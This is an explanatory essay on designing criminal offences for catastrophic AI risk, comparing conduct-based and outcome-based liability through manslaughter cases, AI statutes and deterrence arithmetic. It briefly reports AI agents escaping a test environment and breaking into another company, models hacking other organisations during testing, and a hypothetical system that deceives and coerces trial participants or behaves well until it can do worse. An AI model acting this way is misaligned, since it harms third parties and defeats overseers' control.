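# Conduct-based and outcome-based criminal offences for catastrophic AI risk

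## Conduct, danger and harm in criminal law

Criminal offences for catastrophic AI risk would let a state prosecute the builders of the most capable AI models when their decisions expose the public to mass death or damage on a similar scale. Anyone who drafts such an offence has to decide what completes it. An *outcome-based offence* is complete only when the defendant has caused a stated harm, such as a death. A *conduct-based offence* is complete when the forbidden act or omission takes place, whether or not harm follows. Road traffic law already uses both forms, often for the same piece of driving.

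### The parts of a crime

Most crimes combine a wrongful act (*actus reus*) with a culpable state of mind (*mens rea*, or the mental element). Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* uses these Latin terms in its guide to criminal liability for generative AI. An outcome-based offence also requires a result and a causal link between the act and that result.

Exact definitions differ between countries. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) provides a convenient set. The Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, approved this model statute in 1962 for state legislatures to adapt. By the Institute's count, it had influenced thirty-four new state codes by 1983, some heavily and some hardly at all.

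Under the Code, a person can be guilty of an offence for failing to act only if the law defining the offence expressly makes the omission sufficient, as with failing to file a tax return, or if another law imposes a duty to act, as with parents' duty to care for their infant children. A "person" can be a corporation. Much of AI safety consists of things a company might fail to do, such as running a test or reporting an incident, so it matters a good deal whether the company has a legal duty to do them.

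For the mental element the Code has four states of mind. Take a demolition contractor whose explosion kills a man asleep in the building.

- **Purpose.** The contractor wants the man dead. Causing the result is the "conscious object".
- **Knowledge.** The contractor has no wish to kill, but has seen the man through a window and is practically certain that he will die.
- **Recklessness.** The contractor knows that people often sleep there and fires the charges without sending anyone to look. In the Code's words, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk".
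- **Negligence.** The thought of sleepers never crosses the contractor's mind, though it should have.

Recklessness differs from negligence in requiring that the defendant be aware of the risk. Both require a substantial and unjustifiable risk, though the Code does not quantify "substantial", and a gross departure from the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person. The Code's negligence is therefore considerably worse than the ordinary carelessness that can give rise to a civil claim. It is close to what English lawyers call *gross negligence*, which means falling so far below the expected standard of care that the law treats the failure as criminal.

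Under the American Law Institute's further rules, proof of a worse state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a lesser one. If a statute does not specify a state of mind, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness. A person can be convicted without any fault only for minor offences that carry nothing heavier than a fine. A person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. This last rule could matter for someone who avoids a test because they fear the result.

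A defendant causes a result only if it would not have happened without their conduct. The Code also sets further limits on liability. For crimes of recklessness or negligence, the result must fall within the risk that the defendant knew about or should have known about. The defendant can still be liable if a different person was hurt or if the actual harm was less serious than the likely harm. If the result differs from the risk in some other way, it must still be the same kind of harm and not "too remote or accidental" to bear on guilt.

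### Kinds of offence

Britain's *Road Traffic Act 1988* has both conduct-based and outcome-based driving offences. Driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Both are crimes even if no one is harmed, and each has further versions for when the driver kills or seriously injures someone. A man who glances at his phone and drifts across the centre line commits careless driving, a conduct-based offence. If he kills a cyclist by doing so, he commits the outcome-based offence of causing death by careless driving. That offence took effect in 2008, and the version for serious injury only in 2022.

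An *endangerment offence* is a conduct-based offence in which the wrong is exposing others to danger. In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff defines endangering someone as creating, by act or omission, a significant risk that the person will suffer harm. Under this definition, people can endanger others without realising it, but whether they should be punished for doing so is a separate question.

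*Concrete endangerment* requires proof that someone or something was actually in danger on the occasion charged. Under such a law, if a driver speeds past a school while children are crossing, the prosecutor has to show that those children were at risk. *Abstract endangerment* bans a type of act because it is usually dangerous, and the prosecutor need not show danger in the case. Drunk driving is the standard example, since a driver over the alcohol limit is guilty even on an empty road. Fissell's *Abstract risk and the politics of the criminal law* also puts the speed limit in this class, since many people break it without putting anyone at risk. The driver who speeds past the school can therefore break a law of either type.

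German law has two drink-driving offences that can apply to the same journey. Duff and Marshall (2015) compare them in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*. Driving while unfit through drink carries up to one year in prison. If the driver thereby endangers another person's life or limb, or valuable property, the maximum is five years.

The line between concrete and abstract endangerment is less clear than these examples suggest. Duff and Marshall imagine a driver who takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road, not knowing whether anything is coming. If the driver narrowly misses an oncoming car, they have endangered someone. If the road is empty, they have endangered nobody but have still taken a risk of doing so. English law calls both dangerous driving, but German theorists would count only the near miss as concrete endangerment. Another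 driver is over the legal alcohol limit but knows, perhaps from tests, that this much alcohol does not impair her. She neither creates nor takes an unreasonable risk, but she is still guilty of an offence. Duff and Marshall think it misleading to call her offence any kind of endangerment, though the label is common.

*Inchoate offences*, chiefly attempt and conspiracy, cover steps towards another crime. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Introductory Commentary* to its chapter on them describes conduct that is designed to end in a crime but fails to because the police intervene or the offender miscalculates. A woman who shoots at her business partner intending to kill, but misses, has committed attempted murder. Under the American Law Institute's definitions, a person who attempts to cause a result must act with the purpose of causing it or the belief that it will follow. If the plan is still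 unfinished, the defendant must also have taken a "substantial step" that strongly confirms the criminal purpose. Conspiracy requires an agreement made with the purpose of promoting the crime.

Attempts and endangerment offences can both be committed without anyone being hurt. Duff distinguishes them by whether the defendant was trying to cause harm. An attacker who shoots at someone and misses has failed, while a dangerous driver who hits nobody has not failed at anything and may well be relieved.

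Three more terms overlap with these. A *procedural breach* is a failure to complete a required step, such as a test, a report or a licence application, whether or not the failure creates danger. Driving without a licence is a procedural breach, however skilled the driver is. A *substantive risk offence*, such as dangerous driving, depends on the danger created rather than on a missed step. A *harm aggravator* is a rule that raises the penalty for a conduct-based offence when death or another stated harm results. The *Road Traffic Act 1988* has a similar effect because it creates a separate offence of causing death by driving while unlicensed or uninsured.

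### Frontier models, thresholds and catastrophe

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Lawmakers have mostly defined these models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

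A *pre-release evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, run before the public gets access to it. For biological weapons, the tester checks whether the model gives someone without expert training real help in making or spreading a pathogen. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a law or a company's own policy requires added safeguards or a halt. Developers use the evaluation to find out whether a model has reached the threshold.

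The two ideas appear together in Illinois's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026). The bill creates no crime, but it would shield a developer from liability for certain disasters if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published, among other things, a safety protocol. The protocol would have to summarise the developer's testing procedures, its thresholds, how it will judge whether a model has reached one, and what the developer might do if a model has.

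SB 3444 also provides useful numerical thresholds for a catastrophe, which it calls "critical harm". The term applies when a frontier model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The harm must result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

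Enacted laws set a lower figure. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a virtually identical definition in New York's law and in the statute Illinois enacted in July 2026. All three laws exclude harm from information that is already public.

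The two definitions differ in more than the number, because critical harm has already happened, while catastrophic risk is a possibility that can exist on the day of a release that turns out to hurt nobody. Critical harm would therefore suit an outcome-based offence and catastrophic risk a conduct-based one, although neither definition was written for a criminal court.

### One release, four endings

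A hypothetical statute requires every frontier developer to test a new model for help with biological weapons before release, and makes it a crime to release a model without the test. (California's law works mainly through published frameworks and reports instead.) The chief executive of a developer that is behind schedule knows that the previous model came close to the company's own threshold and that the new one is much more capable. She cancels the test and releases the model. She does not want anyone to die and is far from certain that anyone will. She is probably reckless, but if the danger had never occurred to her, she would be negligent at most.

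She has made an omission, the skipped test, and an act, the release. From there the story can end in four ways.

1. Nothing happens.
2. A small group uses the model to plan an attack and begins growing a pathogen, and the police arrest them in time.
3. The group carries out the attack and fifty people die.
4. The group carries out the attack and a million people die.

The table shows which offences are complete in each ending, assuming that a statute creates each offence and that the prosecutor can prove the mental element.

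| Offence | 1. Nothing happens | 2. Police stop the plot | 3. Fifty die | 4. A million die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract endangerment: releasing a frontier model without the test | Complete | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Concrete endangerment: putting people in danger by the release | Only with proof that someone was in danger | Complete, if the model added to the danger | Complete, if the model added to the danger | Complete, if the model added to the danger |
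| Inchoate: conspiracy or attempt to murder | Nobody | The plotters, not the developer | The plotters, not the developer | The plotters, not the developer |
| Outcome-based: homicide by the developer | No | No | Complete, if the release caused the deaths | Complete, if the release caused the deaths |
| Outcome-based: causing a catastrophe, using SB 3444's figures | No | No | No | Complete, if the release caused the deaths |

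The offence in the top row is a procedural breach. It is also an abstract endangerment offence if the legislature banned untested releases because they are often dangerous. Either way, the offence was complete on release day, regardless of what happens later.

Ending 1 is like the blind corner case, except that nobody may ever learn whether the danger was real. The model may have been harmless, or it may have been able to guide a novice through the whole process but nobody with bad intentions happened to ask. These two possibilities look the same from outside, and only the second could support a charge of concrete endangerment.

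In ending 2, danger is much easier to show because there are identifiable plotters and a real pathogen. But if an informer had controlled the group from its first meeting, the defence would argue that the public was never at risk. The plotters are guilty of conspiracy. They are very likely guilty of attempt too, because the American Law Institute lists possession of materials specially designed for the crime among the steps that can suffice. The chief executive is guilty of neither, because she neither agreed to a murder nor intended one.

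A homicide charge becomes possible in ending 3. Under the Model Penal Code's homicide sections, which Open Casebook reprints, a reckless killing is manslaughter, or murder if it shows extreme indifference to the value of human life. A negligent killing is negligent homicide. Each charge requires proof that the release caused the deaths. If the plotters could have got the same instructions from a textbook or a rival's model, the deaths might have happened anyway, and the charge would fail. Even if the help was essential, causation is still in question because the plotters themselves decided to kill after the release.

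Fifty deaths also fall short of every statutory threshold for a catastrophe, which is 100 in SB 3444 and "more than 50" in California, New York and Illinois. Serious injuries count too, so one seriously injured survivor would bring the total to fifty-one. Whether the release carried a catastrophic risk under California's definition depends on what was foreseeable when the developer released the model, so the toll does not settle that question.

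Ending 4 is the only one in which every offence in the table is complete, and even there only the plotters commit the conspiracy and the attempt. The Code's homicide sections have no separate grade for mass killing, so causing a million deaths would be the same crime as causing one, committed a million times.

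## Manslaughter-style liability after an AI disaster

In the ending where fifty people die, a prosecutor could open a case without any AI statute, because most legal systems already punish some unintentional killings. English lawyers group these under *involuntary manslaughter*, and the form that best fits a careless product release is *gross negligence manslaughter*. Its leading case, *R v Adomako* (1994), concerned an anaesthetist who did not notice that a patient's oxygen tube had come loose.

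### The elements, applied to fifty deaths

English judges have since set out the elements of the offence, most fully in *R v Broughton* (2020). To convict the chief executive who cancelled the biological weapons test and released the model, the prosecutor would have to prove all of the following.

1. She owed the people who died a duty of care. A doctor plainly owes one to a patient, but these victims had no dealings with the developer. English courts seldom make anyone responsible for protecting strangers from another person's crime. They make exceptions for people who create a source of danger, and the prosecutor would have to rely on one.
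2. She breached the duty. This is the easy part, because the hypothetical statute required the test.
3. There was a serious and obvious risk of death at the time, and a reasonable person in her position would have foreseen it.
4. The breach caused the deaths, or at least made more than a minimal contribution to them. Her best defence is that the plotters themselves chose to kill. In *R v Kennedy* (2007) the House of Lords held that a man who supplied heroin had not caused the death of an adult who freely chose to inject it.
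5. The breach was bad enough to count as a crime, which is a question for the jury. Cancelling a compulsory safety test because the product is late would give jurors plenty to work with.

Skipped tests make step 3 especially hard to prove. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly at a routine sight test, and so missed a swelling that was a sign of fluid on the brain. He died five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed the optometrist's conviction because foreseeability depended on what she knew at the time, not on what a proper examination would have told her. A developer that never runs the test could make the same argument. But the argument would be weaker for the chief executive, who already knew how close the previous model had come to the threshold.

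In an American state that follows the Model Penal Code, the prosecutor could mostly avoid the question of duty, because the release is an act. The argument would be about whether the chief executive was reckless or only negligent.

The company itself could also be charged. Britain created the offence of *corporate manslaughter* in 2007, after prosecutions of large companies repeatedly failed. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open in 1987, 193 people died. The judge directed the jury to acquit the operator because prosecutors could not prove the crime against anyone senior enough to represent the company. Under the 2007 Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care to the victim. Senior management's role must be a substantial element of the breach.

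Jurors can therefore add together the failings of several managers. They would hardly need to in the hypothetical case, because the chief executive gave the order herself. If a middle manager had quietly dropped the test, the prosecutor would have to show that senior management ran the company in a way that let it happen. Only the organisation can be convicted under the Act, and the penalty is an unlimited fine. The prosecutor would face the same difficulties over duty and causation as in the case against the chief executive.

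### Advantages of waiting for harm

Deaths are a much clearer trigger for criminal liability than the creation of a danger. After fifty deaths, investigators have bodies, a date and a pathogen to sequence. If nothing had happened, the prosecution and defence would be arguing over how likely a disaster had been, using test methods that may be a year or two out of date.

Jurors in a manslaughter case must still find that the risk of death was obvious beforehand, so the claim often made for this model, that nobody has to estimate a risk, is only partly true. They know by then that the danger was real, which makes the finding easier to reach, and possibly too easy, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable.

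Manslaughter-style liability also benefits careful firms. A company that releases ten models without hurting anyone is not prosecuted, and it can choose its own precautions, so the legislature doesn't have to guess which tests will matter in three years. But the same applies to a reckless company that avoids causing harm only by luck.

### Causation through a model and many hands

Even if all fifty deaths can be traced to a pathogen the group made with the model's help, the prosecutor still has to prove that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have fixed or withheld the model, and that the group would have failed without it. If a juror were 90 per cent sure of each step, and the steps were independent, the juror would be only about 73 per cent sure of all three, which is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecutor could drop the first two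 steps by treating the release itself as the breach. But then the jury would have to find that releasing this particular model was grossly negligent, which depends heavily on what the chief executive could foresee.

If there are no plotters, and a model working as an autonomous agent disables a hospital's systems, no human murderer stands between the developer and the deaths. The difficulty then lies within the system itself, as *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) describes in detail. Because an AI system is not a legal person, it counts only as an intermediary. Its contribution matters to the extent that a court can attribute it to a human act or omission, such as faulty programming, training errors or a failure to monitor.

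Finding the human at fault is an old problem, which scholars call the *problem of many hands*. An AI system's behaviour is shaped by its designers, trainers and users, and by the people who monitor it after release, so it can be hard to pick out the mistake that caused the harm. Sachoulidou points out that this difficulty was already one of the main arguments for making companies criminally liable. She thinks AI adds unpredictability. A system that learns may behave quite differently from what its designer envisaged, which can make the causal link impossible to verify or even break it. In such a case she would rather accept a gap in responsibility than convict whichever human happened to be "in the loop".

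Her article draws largely on debates about self-driving cars, and its arguments apply unevenly to frontier models. Although thousands of people may have shaped the model, only one person cancelled the test, which makes responsibility for that decision easier to assign. Assigning responsibility is much harder when the failure was diffuse, for example when six teams each assumed that another team was doing the same check.

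### Foreseeability and the Fukushima trial

Unpredictability also affects the mental element. Sachoulidou argues that a person who never thought about the danger can still be negligent, but only if they could have foreseen the harm in the circumstances. Where a system's own learning makes the harm unpredictable, she argues, negligence cannot fill the gap in liability and should not be stretched to do so. She makes an exception for someone with a legal duty to supervise and interrupt the system, though this exception is of little use if the supervisor has no real control or no time to react.

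The standard of care is unsettled too. Technical standards will increasingly define what a careful developer does, and industry helps write them. Sachoulidou worries that companies may shape them to save money and then cite their compliance as a defence. The underlying doctrine is *permissible risk*, under which society accepts the danger that remains in a useful activity once everyone has taken proper care. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) examines whether German law could treat AI risks this way, which would leave nobody liable for the harm.

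Judging by the Fukushima prosecution, a frontier developer may be able to plead ignorance successfully even if it has put the danger in writing, for example by publishing a capability threshold for biological weapons.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, according to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case*. Japan's Prosecution Review Commissions, panels of citizens who can overrule prosecutors, then forced a case against TEPCO's former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama, 2020) dates the charges to 2015–2016.

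The charge was professional negligence resulting in death and injury. It covered 44 deaths, mostly of sick and elderly people evacuated from a hospital, and 13 injuries from hydrogen explosions. According to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*, the trial began in June 2017 and the state-appointed lawyers asked for five-year sentences. Their central evidence was a calculation TEPCO received in 2008, which found that waves of more than 15 metres could hit the coast. The calculation was based on a 2002 government assessment of earthquake risk.

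The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019. The judge accepted that they may have known of the risk of a major tsunami, but was not persuaded that they could have put defences in place in time. The lawyers argued that TEPCO could have shut the plant until the defences were ready, but the court said a shutdown would have had a "social impact" because TEPCO was responsible for supplying electricity. This reasoning is close to permissible risk in practice, and a developer whose model ran in hospitals and banks could make a similar argument against withdrawing it.

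Japan's Supreme Court made the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto final on 5 March 2025, after Katsumata's death had ended the case against him. Newsday reported that the court found the 2002 assessment was not considered reliable and that the executives could not have predicted a tsunami of that size from it. Shareholders had won a civil suit, where the burden of proof is lower, but three months after the Supreme Court's decision the Tokyo High Court cancelled the order that four former executives pay the company more than 13 trillion yen, according to CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*.

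So a written numerical warning three years before the disaster did not make the harm foreseeable enough to convict. A developer's own test result would be stronger evidence than an outside projection about earthquakes. But evaluations of dangerous capabilities can also be disputed, and a defence lawyer would look for experts who had doubted them.

### Companies and their executives

The TEPCO executives also said they had not run day-to-day operations and had trusted the people in charge of nuclear safety. Such claims are often true in a big company, where senior people set budgets and schedules, junior people know where the danger is, and perhaps nobody has both the knowledge and the authority.

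The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven workers. In November 2012, American prosecutors indicted two BP supervisors who had been on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, accusing them of mishandling a pressure test that should have warned them about the well. The indictment included eleven counts of involuntary manslaughter and eleven under a separate statute on deaths caused by neglect aboard ships. A judge dismissed the ship counts in 2013 because the statute did not cover men in their jobs, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. That December, prosecutors dropped the manslaughter counts because they concluded that they could no longer prove them. This left only a misdemeanour pollution charge. Vidrine pleaded guilty and received ten months' probation, and a jury acquitted Kaluza in 2016.

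BP fared worse in the prosecutions than its employees did. In November 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to eleven felony counts over the deaths, along with other charges, and to pay $4 billion. Prosecutors charged nobody above the two supervisors with causing the deaths.

A pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, leaked toxic gas on the night of 2 December 1984, killing thousands of people. Investigators first charged the managers with culpable homicide, which carried up to ten years in prison. In 1996 India's Supreme Court reduced the charge to causing death by negligence, with a maximum of two years, because the evidence did not show that the managers knew the plant was likely to kill. A court in Bhopal convicted seven of them on 7 June 2010, more than 25 years after the leak. It sentenced each to two years in prison and granted them bail the same day.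 Warren Anderson, the American head of the parent company, never returned to India to stand trial and died in 2014.

These three cases are not a representative sample, and people remember them partly because the prosecutions failed. Still, they failed for different reasons, and no single change in the law would remove them all.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

The closest thing to a homicide case against an AI developer is Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured others at Florida State University. A year later, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened the investigation after prosecutors had read the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI,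 ChatGPT* (2026), relies on the law of aiding and abetting, under which a person who helps or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it.

ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors must either charge someone at OpenAI or find a way to charge the company. Aiding and abetting is hard to prove because Florida's standard jury instructions require the helper to have consciously intended the crime, whereas manslaughter can be based on culpable negligence. Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, along with lists of its managers and of the staff working on ChatGPT. By September the office was examining what executives knew and how involved they were, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

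OpenAI's defences closely follow the elements of manslaughter. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* carries a company statement that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged any harm, which is an argument about causation. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a civil suit over the shooting, the company disputed foreseeability and duty, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

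The criminal investigation was still open in September 2026, and no charge against OpenAI had been announced. That month, CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* described Uthmeier's plan for new corporate penalties. Companies whose AI products are involved in a crime would face fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor or suspension from doing business in the state. Without a special session, legislators would not consider the plan before March 2027. The proposal suggests, though it does not prove, that Uthmeier doubts whether existing law applies to OpenAI.

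Meanwhile, the state has pursued a civil case against OpenAI, which it filed in June. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported on 28 September that Uthmeier had asked for a temporary injunction. A civil court can order a company to stop before anyone else is hurt, which a manslaughter prosecution cannot do.

### A failure-to-prevent offence

In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Darryl Slabe (2026) would keep harm as the trigger for liability but not require proof of a guilty mind. Slabe is a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former policy adviser in Australia, where Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences. The proposal borrows its structure from a British fraud offence of 2023. Under that law, if someone associated with a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is guilty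 unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant company developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could then avoid conviction only by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed, and expects the trial to centre on a public examination of the company's safeguards.

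An alternative is to treat the AI as an employee. American law holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their work and for its benefit, and the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would extend this to AI systems that a company controls and benefits from. Slabe has three objections. The quality of the company's safeguards would have no bearing on its guilt. Courts would have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which may be difficult and expensive to prove. And prosecutors would have to fit a machine's behaviour to the elements of a crime written for humans, while the new offence would require them to prove only the harm and its connection to the company's systems.

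Strict liability, which allows no defence of due care, would be simpler still. Slabe accepts it for compensation claims and for regulatory breaches such as releasing a model without a required audit. He thinks using it for a serious crime would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express, since a court could convict a company that was ready to prove it had taken due care. He also thinks it would deter useful work. Transporting nuclear waste has one narrow purpose, so society loses little if strict liability discourages some of it, but the benefits of AI are much broader.

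In the ending with fifty deaths, Slabe's offence would work well against the developer. A company that had cancelled a compulsory test would struggle to prove it took reasonable precautions, and prosecutors would not have to show who knew what. Causation is less certain. Slabe's formal definition requires that the AI system's conduct "caused" the harm, but he says elsewhere that a material contribution would be enough. The second standard more easily covers a model that helped human killers. Foreseeability would still matter, because a company in TEPCO's position would argue in its defence that reasonable precautions do not include protection against something nobody could predict, though it would now have to prove this itself. Since the offence convicts the company, the chief executive would avoid prison unless prosecutors could also prove ordinary manslaughter against her.

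Cancelling the same test is not a crime under this offence if nobody uses the model to hurt anyone, or if the police arrest the group in time. The threshold would also exclude smaller harms. Slabe wrote in response to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and he wants a criminal court to be able to judge the precautions in cases like that one. He says the damage was contained, so his offence would cover that incident only if legislators set the threshold far below fifty deaths.

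## The argument for punishing risky conduct before any harm

The usual case for punishing the cancelled test itself, even if nobody is hurt, rests on deterrence, and it goes like this:

1. A threat of punishment deters according to how severe the punishment is and how likely it seems.
2. Punishment after a catastrophe may be unlikely, because the courts, the evidence or the defendants may be gone.
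3. It also cannot be severe enough, because no sentence grows with the number of dead.
4. People who expect no disaster will discount a penalty that depends on one.
5. So the threat has to attach to the risky act.

The argument is only about what would change a developer's behaviour. It leaves open whether someone who takes a risk deserves more punishment if it kills people.

### Expected days in prison

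Economists usually multiply the severity of a punishment by its likelihood. Suppose the chief executive believes that the untested model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and that if it did, she would have a 20 per cent chance of receiving a 20-year prison sentence. Her expected penalty is 0.001 × 0.2 × 20 years, or about a day and a half in prison.

If skipping the test instead carries one year in prison, and the authorities detect and prove it 30 per cent of the time, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 1 year, or about 110 days. That is 75 times the previous figure, even though the sentence is one-twentieth as long.

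All of these figures are illustrative. The table shows what happens when one or two of them change.

| Assumption changed | Expected penalty tied to the disaster | Expected penalty tied to the skipped test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.5 days | 110 days |
| Punishment after a disaster is certain | 7 days | 110 days |
| It is certain, and the sentence is 50 years | 18 days | 110 days |
| She puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 hours | 110 days |
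| She puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 | 146 days | 110 days |
| The authorities catch only 1 in 100 skipped tests | 1.5 days | 4 days |

The low chance of disaster accounts for most of the gap. With the other figures unchanged, the disaster penalty becomes the larger threat only if she puts that chance above 7.5 per cent. The chance of detection matters too, but it would have to fall from 30 per cent to about 1 in 250 before the two threats were equal. Whether 30 per cent is realistic depends on how she breaks the rule. If developers had to file their test results before release, a missing test would be easy to spot, but a half-hearted or faked one would be much harder to catch.

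The calculation treats a 1 in 5,000 chance of 20 years in prison as equivalent to a certain day and a half, but real people don't think this way. Criminologists have mostly found that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its length, which would widen the gap, though a long sentence might do more to deter someone who particularly dreads one. The calculation also leaves out what she gains. If releasing first is worth a fortune to her, even 110 expected days in prison may not stop her.

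A drawback of conduct-based offences is that they can punish more people than outcome-based ones without deterring more. The abstract of Garoupa and Obidzinski's *The Scope of Punishment* reports this result for a simple model in which offenders care only about the average penalty. If 1,000 executives skipped the test despite the threat, the conduct-based offence in the example would convict about 300 of them and impose 300 years in prison in total, although only about one of the 1,000 releases would lead to a disaster. The outcome-based offence would probably convict nobody.

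### Warning shots and punitive damages

Prosecutors failed to convict senior executives after Fukushima even though Japan's courts were working normally, so the 20 per cent chance of punishment may not be too pessimistic. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that even a lesser catastrophe could leave the legal system unable to function. He is writing about civil damages, but both points also apply to prosecutions.

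The premise that the courts would disappear holds mainly for the very worst disasters. Courts in most countries kept working, if slowly, through the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people. If an engineered pathogen killed a million people, there would probably still be prosecutors, under enormous public pressure to charge someone. The argument does not depend on this premise, since even certain punishment raises the expected penalty in the example to only a week.

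A better objection is that smaller harms usually come first, and the state can punish those. IBA Global Insight's *AI accountability* provides some evidence for this, noting that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed within a few weeks that their models had inadvertently hacked other organisations during testing. If a developer can expect several such incidents before any catastrophe, the chance that it faces a penalty tied to harm is much higher than 1 in 1,000.

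Weil proposes a civil alternative to criminal punishment based on this idea. He would make frontier developers strictly liable for the harm they cause, as the law already does for people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. He would also add *punitive damages*, or payments beyond the victim's loss, whenever a modest harm could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. His example is an AI system that manipulates people into joining a clinical trial it is running. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company would pay for their injuries and also for the much larger risk it took by deploying a system that would deceive and coerce people.

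How well this works depends on how many warning shots there are for each catastrophe. Suppose a developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion. With 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, courts could charge up to $10 billion for each one, enough to make developers bear the cost of a $10 trillion disaster. With only ten, the total would be $100 billion, and the developer could ignore the other 99 per cent of the harm. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that if warning shots turn out to be rare, society may need a further safeguard, such as requiring approval before release, as with new drugs.

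Weil's proposal seems best suited to autonomous agents that misbehave often and in small ways, although he recognises that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to do something worse. It is less suited to the biological weapons case, because if the police stop the plotters before anyone falls ill, nobody has an injury to sue over, however close the public came to disaster. A conduct-based offence would cover that case. But under any offence that required proof of serious danger, a prosecutor would face much the same problem as courts awarding punitive damages, which would have to estimate how bad things might have been.

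### The ceiling on punishment

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains why the threat of liability stops growing with the size of a disaster beyond a certain point. Nobody can pay more than they own, so someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage and spend too little on making it safe.

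In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and ℓ is the harm an accident would do. Society does best if the company chooses the level of care that minimises

*x* + *p(x)*ℓ.

But a company with assets *y*, smaller than ℓ, has no more than *y* to lose. If it cares only about its average losses and has to pay for any accident it causes, it minimises

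*x* + *p(x)y*

instead. It behaves as if the accident could only do *y* worth of damage. Once the possible harm exceeds its assets, a hundredfold increase in that harm does not make it any more careful.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe when the company is liable only for negligence. Proper care then removes its liability completely, rather than just making an accident less likely, so the company may take full care even if its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm. Gross negligence manslaughter creates a similar incentive. If the chief executive had run the test and acted on the results, she would have had little to fear from prosecutors. But she would have avoided only the expected penalty, which in the example is a day and a half.

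There is also a limit to how severely prison can punish someone. An American court can impose consecutive sentences that total thousands of years, but a defendant can serve only until she dies. If the chief executive would already spend the rest of her life in prison for fifty deaths, a longer sentence for a million would be no worse for her.

One reply is that a developer who would die in the disaster already has every reason to be careful. This is plausible for extinction, but much less so for anything smaller. If a disaster killed a million people spread evenly around the world, the chief executive's chance of being one of them would be about 1 in 8,000. Given the 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster happening, her risk of dying from the release would be about 1 in 8 million.

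Even in the extinction case, fear for her own life can deter her only up to a limit, as a prison sentence can. She would lose one life, and the other eight billion would affect her decision only if she cared about them. American loggers face roughly a 1 in 1,000 risk of death at work every year for fairly ordinary pay. Someone who expects a new model to make them extremely rich, or to cure diseases, might willingly accept that risk.

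### Developers who expect no disaster

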